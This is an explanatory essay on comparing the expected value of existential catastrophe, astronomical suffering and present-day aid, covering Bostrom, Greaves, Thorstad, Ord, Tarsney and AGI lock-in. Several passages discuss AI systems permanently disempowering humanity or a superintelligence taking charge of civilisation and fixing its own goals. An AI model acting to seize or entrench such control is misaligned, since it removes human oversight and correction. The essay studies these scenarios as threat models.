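# Permanent outcomes from advanced AI, extreme suffering and present needs: how the expected values are compared

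## The question and the terms it needs

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could change the world in ways that nobody can later undo. Researchers who study such changes worry about two very different kinds of disaster. One is a lost future, in which humanity dies out or permanently loses control of what happens to it. Few people may suffer for long, and most of the loss is the happy lives that would have followed. The other is suffering on a vast scale, in which an enormous number of beings come into existence and live in torment.

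Some philosophers hold that a lost future can be about as bad as vast suffering, and that both matter far more than illness, poverty and the other concerns of people alive now. Others reply that a happy life that never begins is no loss to anyone. They disagree partly about facts, such as how many beings the future could hold, and partly about values, such as how much happiness it takes to make up for a given amount of suffering. Some of the disagreement arises because writers use "existential", "permanent" and "comparable" in more than one sense.

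### Expected value

People usually compare uncertain options by their expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a rescue team can either drive to a village, where it is certain to save 10 people, or drive to a town, where it has a 20% chance of saving 100 people and an 80% chance of arriving too late to save any. Going to the village has an expected value of 10 lives, and going to the town has an expected value of 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 0 = 20 lives, even though the team would most likely save nobody there. People who accept this arithmetic can still disagree about whether the team should go to the town.

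The same sum can be used for the future as a whole. In *The basic case for better futures*, MacAskill and Trammell (2025), at the research organisation Forethought, approximate the expected value of the future by multiplying the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century by the expected value of the future if we do avoid it. This is a good approximation as long as the failures are worth about zero, because their term in the sum is then negligible. A future full of suffering would be worth far less than zero, so anyone who gives it a non-negligible probability has to include it, either as a separate term or by lowering the expected value of survival.

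### Outcomes that nobody can undo

An irreversible outcome is a state of the world that no later choice could undo. Such an outcome can be good, as the permanent eradication of smallpox would be. The bad cases are called existential catastrophes, meaning extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used much the same definition in *Astronomical Waste* (2003).

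"Potential" is the loose word here. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, tries it out on an imagined global dictatorship that will very probably last until humanity dies out, but has about a 1% chance of falling. If potential means the best future that remains possible, the dictatorship has destroyed none of it, since the best future is still possible. Yet 99 times in 100 that future never arrives. Greaves concludes that "potential" only makes sense here as expected value. Write E[V] for the expected value of the future, C for the event in question and X for the immediate, painless extinction of humanity. C is then an existential catastrophe if

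E[V] − E[V if C happens] > α × (E[V] − E[V if X happens])

where α is a large fraction. Greaves considers both 90% and 50% reasonable. To see it work with invented numbers, let the future have an expected value of 50, extinction a value of 0, and α be 0.9. An event then has to cost more than 45 to qualify. If life under the dictatorship is worth 0 and its fall would restore the full 50, the expected value after the takeover is 0.01 × 50 = 0.5. The takeover costs 49.5, so it qualifies despite the chance of escape.

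Greaves prefers a causal reading of the "if" in the formula. On that reading, if a dictatorship is permanent from the day it takes power and the public finds this out thirty years later, the catastrophe is the takeover. The discovery is terrible news, but it doesn't make the dictatorship permanent.

Dictatorships of this kind are an example of lock-in, in which values, rulers or institutions become fixed for a very long time or for ever. Anthony DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, uses the broader notion of a persistent state, which the world, once in it, does not leave for a very long time, if ever. Lock-in overlaps only partly with existential catastrophe, because good institutions could also become fixed, and extinction is a permanent catastrophe that does not fix anyone's values.

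A loss can also be as large as extinction without being permanent. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, more than the expected number of people from the year 2200 onwards, and keeps them all in unrelieved torture. The victims have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 things return to normal. With enough victims, the drop in expected value matches that of extinction. Greaves regards the case as unrealistic and sees some reason to include permanence in the definition to exclude it. Still, the case shows that permanence matters in these comparisons because it makes a loss last long enough to become very large, and that a short loss can be just as large if it affects enough people.

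### Suffering on an astronomical scale

An s-risk, or suffering risk, is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale that is large even compared with the suffering otherwise expected in the future. The comparison with expected future suffering comes from *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that specialises in such risks. Other writers compare it with past suffering. *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering*, by the philosopher Simon Knutsson (2025), quotes a definition by Tobias Baumann that requires the suffering to vastly exceed all suffering that has existed on Earth so far. If the future is very large, an event could involve far more suffering than Earth's entire history and still be small compared with the suffering the future would contain anyway. Such an event would meet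 Baumann's definition but not the Center's.

An s-risk need not be a risk of existential catastrophe. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already holds 10³⁵ happy ones. The amount of misery is appalling, but there are still ten billion happy beings for each unhappy one. The future is still good overall unless one unhappy life weighs as much as ten billion happy lives. Conversely, extinction is an existential catastrophe but may involve no astronomical suffering.

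### Whose welfare counts

On the total view, an outcome is better the more total well-being it contains, no matter whose it is. If humanity dies out, the outcome is therefore worse by all the well-being that the people who never exist would have had. This lets Bostrom count each second of delay in settling space as a loss of over ten trillion potential lives, assuming, as he does, that those lives would have been worth living.

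On a person-affecting view, outcomes matter through their effect on people who exist or will exist anyway. Extinction is then bad for the people whose lives it cuts short, but not for the generations that never follow. A strict version of this view also has trouble condemning astronomical suffering, because the sufferers might never have existed if things had gone differently. One way to avoid this problem is to adopt a principle called the Asymmetry. As DiGiovanni states it, creating a life with more suffering than happiness is bad, while creating a life with more good than suffering is at best neutral.

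### Four permanent outcomes, measured from zero

An outcome can be bad because something good is missing or because something terrible is present. Telling these apart requires a zero point, and the natural one is a universe with no welfare, where nobody is happy and nobody suffers. A foregone good is happiness or other value that would have existed but never does. The table compares four permanent outcomes with that zero point.

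| Outcome | Foregone good | Welfare that exists instead | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | All the happiness of future people | None, apart from any animals or machines that can feel | About zero |
| Permanent disempowerment by AI | Whatever humans would have made of the future | That of surviving humans, of the AI systems if they can feel, and of any beings they create | Anywhere from far above zero to far below |
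| A mediocre society locked in | The gap between this society and the best one within reach | Lives that may be better than most lives today | Above zero, far below the best |
| Astronomical suffering | The happiness that the same resources could have supported | Vast numbers of beings in severe pain | Far below zero, unless great happiness exists alongside |

Human extinction has a value of only roughly zero, because wild animals would outlive us. Greaves mentions writers who think humans do so much harm to other species that, even on the total view, our early extinction would be an improvement.

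Disempowerment is the hardest outcome to classify. Greaves argues that a takeover by machines need not be a catastrophe from an impartial standpoint if the machines are themselves intelligent and sentient, or if machines without feelings go on to create large numbers of beings who live well. But DiGiovanni writes that AI systems that permanently disempower humans may also cause s-risks.

Life in the mediocre society need not be grey or empty, even though such a future might achieve only a minute fraction of the value of the best feasible one and so sit close to zero on a scale that runs up to the best. One contributor to the *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that such a world could still be wildly better than ours, with real joys.

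Some writers think the middle of the scale hardly matters. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* uses the term Dichotomy for the claim that the future will almost certainly have either close to zero value or one specific, very high value. If Dichotomy were true, a mediocre lock-in and a future far below zero would both be too unlikely to worry about.

*No easy eutopia*, an essay on how narrow the range of excellent futures may be, uses gambles to put numbers on the scale. A eutopia (an extremely good future) is more than twice as good as some other future if a 50–50 gamble between eutopia and near-term extinction is better than getting that other future for certain. Extinction is the zero point here, which matches the empty universe only if little welfare remains on Earth after we are gone.

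The same method extends to suffering. If a flourishing future is worth 100 and extinction 0, the value of astronomical suffering depends on the odds at which a person considers a gamble between flourishing and that suffering exactly as good as extinction. A person who answers "even odds" values the suffering at −100, and one who needs a 99% chance of flourishing values it at −9,900, because 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 9,900 = 0. Someone who would refuse the gamble unless flourishing were certain can't assign the suffering a finite value. One would expect that refusal from a person with a lexical view, on which no amount of happiness can outweigh some kinds of suffering.

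The arithmetic does not depend on where zero is set. Adding 1,000 to every outcome leaves the options in the same order, and the formula for existential catastrophe above uses only differences. The zero matters to people who think that falling from 100 to 0 and falling from 0 to −100 are different kinds of event. Knutsson, who is one of them, finds it unreasonable to call the state of a lifeless planet a disaster, or to say it would be a disaster if the planet stayed lifeless. He therefore sees nothing in the table's "foregone good" column that anyone needs to put right.

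### Two senses of "comparable"

Someone who claims that a lost future is comparable to astronomical suffering may mean that it would be as bad if it happened, or that it is as bad once its badness is multiplied by its probability. Either claim can easily be true without the other. The numbers below are invented and measure each loss as the drop from a flourishing future worth 100. Disempowerment is left out because its value could lie almost anywhere.

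| Outcome | Value | Loss if it happens | Probability | Loss × probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| A mediocre society locked in | 40 | 60 | 30% | 18 |
| Astronomical suffering | −1,000 | 1,100 | 0.1% | 1.1 |

Astronomical suffering is eleven times as bad as extinction if it happens, but it has the smallest expected loss of these outcomes. The mediocre society is the mildest outcome and has the largest expected loss. Different inputs can change this order. If the suffering is valued at −9,900 instead of −1,000, its expected loss rises to 10, twice that of extinction.

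Published arguments have this structure. DiGiovanni, who wants more work on s-risks, grants that the worst of them seem much less likely than human extinction, so their severity alone cannot justify giving them priority. For mediocre futures, *The case for trying to make good futures better* equates losing half of all future value with a 50% chance of extinction, assuming that survival would otherwise guarantee a near-best future.

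The results of such calculations depend on the value assigned to the future that extinction would destroy. *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival* supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the century and that the future, if we survive, will be worth only 10 points on a scale where the best feasible future is worth 100. Making survival certain would add 0.2 × 10 = 2 points. Making the future as good as possible, with the odds of survival unchanged, would add 0.8 × 90 = 72 points, or 36 times as much. The loss from extinction looks small here because it destroys a future worth 10 points, whereas in the table it destroys one worth 100. Both ways of measuring are legitimate, but figures from one should not be compared with figures from the other.

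### What any answer needs

Five inputs go into the comparison. Size is the number of beings and how well or badly off they are. Duration is how long that lasts. The exchange rate is the number of units of happiness needed to balance one unit of suffering, which is a value judgement that measurement cannot settle. The fourth input is the probability of each outcome, and the fifth is the rule for combining the other four. Expected value is the standard rule, but some people would rather disregard very small probabilities or give extra weight to the worst cases.

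Suppose, again with made-up figures, that extinction prevents a trillion people from living happily for a thousand years, or 10¹⁵ happy years in all. Another outcome puts ten billion beings through a thousand years of agony, or 10¹³ years of suffering. At an exchange rate of 1, extinction is a hundred times as bad if it happens. At a rate of 100 the two are equally bad, and at 10,000 the suffering is a hundred times as bad. If the suffering is also a thousand times less likely than extinction, then extinction has ten times the expected loss even at a rate of 10,000. This comparison assumes the total view. On a person-affecting view, most of the 10¹⁵ happy years are not counted.

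## How large the lost future could be

The size of the future that extinction would destroy depends on how many people could live at once and on how long that could last. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom estimated the number of people for a civilisation that settles the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He assumed about 10¹³ stars. On an estimate he borrowed, a planet-sized computer running on the energy of one star could perform 10⁴² operations per second. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷ operations per second or fewer, and simulating enough of a person's surroundings to make the experience convincing adds little. The sum is then:

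10¹³ stars × 10⁴² operations per second = 10⁵⁵ operations per second

10⁵⁵ ÷ 10¹⁷ per brain = 10³⁸ simulated people at any one time

If each life lasts about a century, settling the supercluster a century later means 10³⁸ fewer lives. A century has about three billion seconds, so each second of delay means roughly 10²⁹ fewer lives.

Nobody has built such a computer, and nobody knows whether a simulated brain would feel anything, so Bostrom also gave a figure for biological people only. If an average star supports ten billion people, the supercluster holds 10²³ at a time, which gives his figure of ten trillion lives lost per second. The two figures differ by a factor of 10¹⁵, so the size of the loss depends heavily on whether simulated lives count.

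### Why a small risk outweighs a long delay

These numbers seem to call for the fastest possible technological progress. Bostrom drew the opposite lesson, because a delay wastes only a slice of the future and extinction wastes all of it. Suppose that the settled future would last T years and produce the same value u every year, and that it has a probability p of happening at all. Its expected value is p × u × T. A delay of d years costs p × u × d, and one more percentage point of survival probability adds 0.01 × u × T. The two balance when

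d = 0.01 × T / p

Galaxies last for billions of years. With T at one billion and p close to 1, the delay comes to 10 million years, and with p at 50% it comes to 20 million. This is why Bostrom claims that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. The yearly value u drops out of the formula, so the claim depends on the future lasting for billions of years once it has begun, and not on the number of stars or the speed of brains.

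Bostrom considers it a weak assumption that the lives would be worth living, because people commonly think that most lives today are. He also assumes that welfare adds up across people, as it does on the total view, and that a benefit does not count for less because it comes later. (He has a separate argument, more favourable to speed, for those who care only about people already alive.)

If part of what makes a future good is its diversity, doubling the population might not double the value. He thinks the loss would still be enormous as long as some significant part of the good grows in proportion to population. He says it would also be enormous under a moderate discount on later benefits. That seems right about the size of the loss, but the trade-off between risk and delay is much more sensitive to these assumptions. At a discount rate of 1% a year, each year of delay takes about 1% off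 the value of everything that follows. A one-percentage-point increase in the chance of survival is then worth a delay of about one year.

Ten years later Bostrom made the same point about a future confined to Earth, using figures quoted in David Thorstad's *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023). If one billion people live on Earth at any time for another billion years, that makes 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸), a change far too small for anyone to notice, then has an expected value of 10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸ lives, or a hundred million.

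### What one safer century is worth

Thorstad accepts the total view and expected value for the sake of argument, but still thinks such figures are far too high, because a civilisation that survives one danger must also survive the next. In *High risk, low reward*, he works this out with a model from Toby Ord, a philosopher who puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six.

In this Simple Model, every century that humanity survives has the same value v, every century carries the same risk r of extinction, and nothing of value happens after extinction. The expected value of the future is

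v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

Now suppose that somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later centuries as they were. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Survivors get this century's value, v, and also the expected value of everything after it, v(1 − r)/r, which together make v/r. The action is therefore worth

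fr × v/r = fv

Halving this century's risk from 20% to 10% is worth exactly as much as halving it from 2% to 1%. When the risk is higher, there is more of it to remove but a shorter future to save, and the two effects cancel. Even removing this century's risk entirely gains only one century's worth of value. A reduction of a fixed number of percentage points, however, is worth less when the risk is higher. Taking a tenth of a percentage point off a 0.2% risk is worth half a century of value, while taking the same amount off a 20% risk is worth a two-hundredth of a century.

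This surprised many readers who saw a high risk as a reason to work on reducing it. Still, fv need not be small. Thorstad cites an estimate that $5,000 spent on bed nets saves a life from malaria, so a billion dollars saves 200,000 lives. If a century of human existence contains ten billion lives, an action costing a billion dollars matches the bed nets once f reaches 0.00002, for example by lowering a 20% risk to 19.9996%. The comparison is crude, since saving a life is not the same as adding a whole one. But it shows that work on extinction risk could pass an ordinary cost-effectiveness test under the Simple Model, even without the astronomical margin that would have made the test unnecessary.

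Thorstad then loosens the assumptions. If later centuries are better or more populous than ours, the future that could be lost is worth more. The table gives his results for an action that cuts this century's risk by 10%.

| How the value of a century grows | Risk 20% per century | Risk 2% | Risk 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| In proportion to time | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
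| With the square of time | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |
| With the cube of time | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v |

The value would grow roughly with the cube of time if people spread through space in all directions at a constant speed. The numbers become astronomical only towards the right of the table, where the risk is low. Thorstad also considers an action that lowers the risk in every future century, which is much more than anybody knows how to do. If the risk starts at 20% per century, cutting it by a tenth in every century is worth five-ninths of a century, and cutting it by nine-tenths is worth 45 centuries.

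### The time of perils

One assumption does bring the astronomical values back. Perhaps the risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan. If the dangerous period lasts N centuries and the risk afterwards is s per century, then cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth

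fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − s)/s

The first part can never exceed v. The second part, which can be huge, is the improved chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of a safe future. With a 20% risk for two centuries and 0.1% afterwards, a 10% cut is worth 16 centuries. (One sentence of the paper gives 160, but its formula and table give 16.) If the later risk is instead one in a million, the same cut is worth about 16,000 centuries.

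The dangerous period also has to be short. If it lasts 50 centuries, the value drops back to 0.1v even when the later risk is only 0.01%. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first has a 64% chance of surviving the weekend and good reason to spend heavily on safety. The second will almost certainly die during the year whatever happens today, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

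Several writers have given reasons to expect a short period of danger, and Thorstad finds them all too weak. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser. Thorstad replies that even a perfectly united world would have limited effect. Several countries already have at least 5% of the world's population, so if they acted for everyone, they would be considering at most twenty times as many people. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies get less out of extra consumption and have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety until the risk approaches zero. But his model treats consumption as the source of danger, while people who expect high risk worry mainly about new technology. It also assumes that societies divide their resources optimally. Settling other planets would protect us against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks together at one in ten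 thousand per century, a tiny part of his total estimate of one in six.

Thorstad sets aside one further reason, that artificial intelligence might end the danger. A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could take charge of civilisation and manage the remaining risks. If it worked as its makers intended, it would remove several of the obstacles he raises against the other proposals. Nations underfund safety because most of the benefit goes to foreigners and because voters are impatient. A single system in control would have neither problem, and if it could fix its goals in place, it might protect people for a very long time. It could also arrive soon, which the formula requires.

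The idea that superintelligence could protect us from other dangers fits the formula better than any other reason for expecting a lasting fall in risk, but it needs more assumptions than Bostrom's original argument did. According to a commenter on *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, we have to believe that one technology is dangerous enough to destroy us and, if we handle it well, powerful enough to protect us from all the others. People who do not expect superintelligence have no reason to accept either claim.

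### Risk per century and risk in total

Thorstad applies the same reasoning to others' published calculations, in which he identifies three "mistakes". The first is to focus on cumulative risk, the chance that a catastrophe strikes at some point over a very long time, rather than the risk in our own century, which is what we can influence. Bostrom's 10⁻⁸ is a change in cumulative risk. For humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting a billion years, a constant risk could be no higher than about 1.8 in a million per century (Thorstad's paper gives 1.6). Many people who cite such figures put the present risk at 15% to 20%, about a hundred thousand times higher.

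No generation can keep the long-run risk low on its own. If the target is an average risk of one in a million per century and we run a risk of one in ten, a hundred thousand later generations would have to run no risk at all to bring the average back to the target. We could not check that they did, and they would be acting mostly for the benefit of people not yet born.

Ord replies to *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* in the comments on its Effective Altruism Forum post. He objects to the word "mistakes" because, he says, Thorstad finds no error in anyone's mathematics and only prefers different assumptions about the facts. He agrees that lowering the risk and keeping it low is hard and that people neglect this, and he points out that he had already written that a high risk per century makes work on this century's risk less valuable. But he denies that Bostrom's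 philanthropist has to cause the whole fall in risk, as long as there is some chance, "say 1 in 1 million", that the risk falls that far for other reasons. He adds that such safety is possible, since the nautilus and its relatives have survived for 500 million years.

Ord is right about who has to cause the fall, but his one-in-a-million chance is too small to support Bostrom's figure for a future on Earth. Suppose that a philanthropist lowers this century's risk by 10⁻⁸, and that the survivors have a one-in-a-million chance of a safe billion years and otherwise soon die out. The expected gain is then about 10⁻⁸ × 10⁻⁶ × 10¹⁶ = 100 lives, rather than a hundred million. It reaches a hundred million only if lasting safety is nearly certain or the future is much larger than a billion people on one planet. If 10²³ people live in each of ten million centuries, the same reduction in risk and the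 same chance of safety give an expected gain of 10¹⁶ lives.

The nautilus is also a doubtful guide to how long humanity could last. It has survived asteroids and changes of climate, natural dangers that Ord himself considers minor for us, but it has never faced dangers from its own inventions.

### Other dangers in the background

The second mistake is to value protection against one danger as if there were no others. Thorstad's example is a 2017 paper by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who asked how valuable it would be to spend $250 billion to cut the risk of extinction from engineered or escaped diseases by 1%. They assumed that Earth would otherwise support ten billion people for a million years, a total of 10¹⁶ years of life. They estimated the biological risk in three ways. The table uses one of these estimates, between 5 and 14 chances in 100,000 per century, to show the effect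 of Thorstad's corrections.

| Assumptions | Cost per year of life gained |
|---|---|
| The original calculation | $18 to $50 |
| Total risk 1% per century, biological risk falls in every century | $18 to $50 |
| Total risk 20% per century, biological risk falls in every century | $7,100 to $20,000 |
| Total risk 1% per century, biological risk falls in this century only | $1,800 to $5,000 |
| Total risk 20% per century, biological risk falls in this century only | $35,000 to $100,000 |

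Thorstad's benchmark is $100 per year of life, roughly what the best global health charities achieve. If the spending helps only in this century, it beats the benchmark in just one case, which combines the highest estimate of biological risk with a total risk of 1%. Governments often pay tens of thousands of dollars for a year of life, so some of the results that miss the benchmark would still be good value by their standards.

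Ord thinks that a million years is a reasonable guess because a typical species lasts about that long, and that it would be more contentious to assume the risk stays high. He adds that a 1 in 400 chance of lasting as long as the nautilus, about 500 million years, would by itself make a million years too low, since that chance adds 1.25 million years to the average. A million years can therefore be a fair average even if humanity will almost certainly die out much sooner. Another commenter asked him why a persistently high risk should be the more contentious assumption, and called this question central to the disagreement.

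### How many people there would be

The third mistake is to assume that people will fill whatever space they have. Thorstad lists several published estimates of the future population, each made by multiplying the number of people a region could support by how long it could support them. He then recalculates these estimates with a constant risk of extinction.

| Where people live | Lives per century | Centuries | Total lives | Expected lives at 20% risk per century | Expected lives at 0.1% risk |
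|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth (Bostrom) | 10⁹ | 10⁷ | 10¹⁶ | 4 × 10⁹ | 10¹² |
| Earth (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10¹⁰ | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 10¹³ |
| Solar system (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10¹⁹ | 10⁸ | 10²⁷ | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 10²² |
| Milky Way (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10²⁵ | 10¹¹ | 10³⁶ | 4 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁸ |

The figure in the last row still looks vast at a 20% risk per century, but only because Thorstad generously assumes that the galaxy is full from the start. Even light takes about 1,300 centuries to reach the far edge of the Milky Way. At a 20% risk per century, the chance that humanity survives that long is about 1 in 10¹²⁶.

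Even the row for ten billion people on Earth may be too high. Women had more than five children on average in 1965 and have about 2.3 now. Demographers expect the world's population to peak by 2100 at no more than 11 or 12 billion and then shrink. Assuming that fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, Mike Geruso and Dean Spears projected that only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born, even with no extinction risk. With that many future people, Bostrom's 10⁻⁸ reduction in risk is worth at most 300 lives.

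Thorstad considers two ways the decline might reverse. Groups that have many children could become most of the population, but fertility is falling quickly in those groups too, and children often do not share their parents' wish for a large family. Technology could make it easier to raise children, but washing machines and disposable nappies did not stop the decline.

Ord admits that the number of people a place could support is often a poor guide to how many will live there. He thinks using that number is still probably better than extending today's trends for millions of years, and that adding scenarios of permanent decline would not change the expected value much. He is clearly right on the last point. If there is a 99% chance of 30 billion more people and a 1% chance of 10¹⁶, the expected number is about 10¹⁴, nearly all of it from the 1%.

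Birth rates are also no guide to the size of a digital population. Bostrom's 10³⁸ people are simulations, which could multiply as fast as someone can build computers. Thorstad leaves them out of his estimates but grants that digital populations designed to value expansion might be far more likely than humans to fill the available space. Many people will dislike his conclusion that anyone who cares about the largest possible futures may have to put the safety of digital minds ahead of human welfare.

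### Tarsney's model and the speed of settlement

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Christian Tarsney considers the related worry that the far future may be enormous but is also hard to predict, and that our influence on it may fade faster than its importance grows. He asks how fast that influence can fade before it becomes better to help people now.

He compares two ways to spend a million dollars. One is a public health programme that provides 10,000 years of healthy life. The other slightly raises the probability that an intelligent civilisation still exists a thousand years from now. To estimate the increase, he supposes that all of humanity, working on nothing else for a thousand years, could raise that probability by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so it raises the probability by p = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He considers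 this estimate far too pessimistic and uses it to make the test hard for longtermism.

After the thousand years, people begin to settle the stars in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light. Six billion people live on Earth and an average of 300 million around each settled star. Each year there is a probability r that something wipes out the difference the money made. The civilisation might perish after all, or, if ours had died out, another might have arisen to take its place. The expected value of the money is

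p × ∫ (value on Earth + value per star × stars settled by year t) × e⁻ʳᵗ dt

The number of settled stars grows with the cube of time, while the term e⁻ʳᵗ reduces the value of later years as a discount rate would. Reducing the risk has the higher expected value if r is below 0.000135 a year, or about 1.3% per century. If people never leave Earth, r must be below about 0.000000012 a year. When most of the value lies in space, making r ten times lower can make the expected value ten thousand times higher.

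Thorstad changes a single number. In his view, settlers who find a new planet with plenty of room will not rush on to the next one. He gives them a thousand years to fill each planet and five light years to the next star, so people spread at 0.005 times the speed of light, twenty times slower than in Tarsney's version. At any given date they have then reached about 8,000 times fewer nearby stars, because 20³ = 8,000. The threshold falls to 0.0000145 a year, or about 0.145% per century. At the old threshold, where the two options used to tie, the health programme is now nearly 5,000 times as good on Tarsney's figures. (Thorstad's paper says five hundred.)

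A threshold of 0.145% is far below the 15% to 20% that many people estimate for this century, but the two figures describe different periods. Tarsney's r applies only after the next thousand years, by which time a dangerous period could be over. The result also depends at least as much on p, which Thorstad does not change. Tarsney mentions a rough estimate by Benjamin Todd that $100 billion could reduce extinction risk by one percentage point, which implies a p of 10⁻⁷. With that value, reducing the risk has the higher expected value whenever r is below about 6% a year, even if nobody ever leaves Earth. Tarsney warns against taking any of these figures too seriously, but estimates of p differ by a factor of five million, which makes the speed of space settlement a secondary matter.

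### When nobody knows the risk

Thorstad's calculations use one level of risk at a time, but nobody knows which level is correct. Suppose we think the long-run risk is equally likely to be 20% or 0.1% per century. In the Simple Model, the future is worth 4 centuries in the first case and 999 in the second, so its expected value is about 500 centuries, most of which comes from the safer scenario. Putting the average risk, about 10%, into the model instead gives only nine centuries, which is far too low.

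The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) replies to Thorstad on this point. He gives only a 10% chance that humanity could bring extinction risk close to zero, and only a 10% chance that nothing else would kill us before then. Together these make reducing the risk a hundred times less valuable. He then gives a 0.01% chance to an estimate that the future could hold 10⁵² happy people. Lowering the risk of extinction by one part in 10²⁰ is then worth an expected 10²⁸ lives, or 10²⁶ after the hundredfold reduction, which is still far more than any health programme could save.

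This reply succeeds as a point about expected value, because the Simple Model's answer stands only if lasting safety is extremely unlikely. In the case above, with two dangerous centuries and a later risk of one in a million, a 10% cut in this century's risk was worth 16,000 centuries. The Simple Model values the same cut at a tenth of a century, so the safe scenario dominates the expected value unless its probability is below about 6 in a million. Thorstad gives good reasons to doubt that lasting safety is likely, but they don't come close to justifying a probability that low, and he sets aside the argument from AI altogether.

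Bentham's Bulldog also argues that a persistently high risk would matter much less if a civilisation could create enormous numbers of happy digital minds within a few centuries, because the future would not then need to last long. On Bostrom's figures, one star could power 10²⁵ simulated people. If they existed two centuries from now and the risk stayed at 20% throughout, the expected number of lives would be about 2.6 × 10²⁵. This avoids most of Thorstad's objections, which concern long periods and human birth rates, but the argument depends on whether such minds are possible and can be happy.

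His remaining claim is that any chance of infinite value makes the expected value infinite. But as one commenter replied, if that chance exists whatever we do, then every option has infinite expected value, and comparing expected values no longer favours reducing risk over anything else. Another commenter doubted that the probability of a reward stays the same as the reward grows, since larger promises are usually less likely to be kept in ordinary life.

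Once Tarsney allows for uncertainty about the annual risk r and about whether people will ever settle space, the expected-value case for improving the far future looks robust, but it may rest on tiny probabilities of astronomically large benefits. In his model with settlement at a tenth of the speed of light, spending the million dollars on the far future has about 0.0003 times the expected value of the health programme when r is 0.001 a year, and about 450 billion times its expected value when r is one in a hundred million. Someone who is 99.9999% sure of the higher risk, and gives the remaining probability to the lower one, would still get an expected value about 450,000 times that of the health programme. Ord, who defends the published estimates, suggested that a better criticism would accept them as expected values and ask whether decisions should be based on expected value.

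## What would make an AI outcome permanent, and what a mediocre one would cost

A change to the future can carry astronomical value only if it lasts. Suppose that a reform improves each century by a fraction b of its normal value v, and that in every century there is a probability q that something wipes the improvement out. The reform is then worth

bv + bv(1 − q) + bv(1 − q)² + … = bv/q

If b is 1%, the reform is worth a fiftieth of a century when q is one half and 100,000 centuries when q is one in ten million. Its benefits also end if civilisation does. At a 20% risk of extinction per century, even an improvement that nothing else can undo lasts only five centuries on average, so the time of perils hypothesis matters here too.

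Extinction is permanent, but almost everything people have done to shape the future has faded. Empires fall and religions split. Many longtermists, who think improving the far future is a key moral priority, expect attempts to improve the quality of the future to "wash out", so they prefer to work on survival. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, replies to this view.

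MacAskill first argues that human extinction might not leave our part of the universe empty. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would settle the region at about 50%. If both chances are one half, the region has a one in four chance of staying empty after human extinction. Preventing extinction is then worth 75% less than if extinction always left the region empty, assuming that the replacements would do as well as we would.

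His second point is about AI takeover. AI systems that disempowered or killed us would probably build a civilisation of their own. Anyone who thinks takeover would be bad in the long run must believe the AIs' civilisation would be worse than ours, which is a judgement about the quality of the future. If we can make that judgement, it is hard to see why we could never compare two futures under human control. This is a good answer to people who want to prevent takeover for the sake of the far future but think we can't predict how good that future would be. But it doesn't settle whether any particular improvement would last.

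### How AI could fix values or rulers in place

*AGI and Lock-in* (Forethought, 2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the most detailed case that a feature of the world could last. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They define a feature of the world as locked in when uncertainty about its long-run form falls sharply, even if change remains possible. For example, a ruler's hold on power would be locked in if the ruler could step down but certainly never will.

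Institutions have always had trouble preserving their founders' intentions, partly because nobody can ask dead founders how their rules apply to technologies they never imagined. With AGI, an institution could store a mind that understands its goals and consult it about new cases. The stored mind need not decay, because errors can be corrected by comparing copies. If each of five copies independently has a 1% chance of recording a particular digit wrongly, the majority will be wrong only about once in 100,000 cases, and adding copies reduces the error rate exponentially. If the copies were spread around the world, only a global catastrophe or deliberate action could destroy them all.

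MacAskill describes how a dominant power could make a constitution permanent. It would train an AGI to enforce the constitution, give it control of AI police and soldiers, and store copies of it in many places. It would occasionally restart the original AGI to check that the versions in use still have the same goals. Two countries could bind themselves to a treaty in much the same way.

The checking is necessary because an AI that keeps learning may change its values. Finnveden and colleagues suggest resetting systems often and giving several fresh copies the same dilemma, with the arguments in a different order for each, to see whether the copies agree. An institution that feared change enough could refuse to consider any new philosophical ideas.

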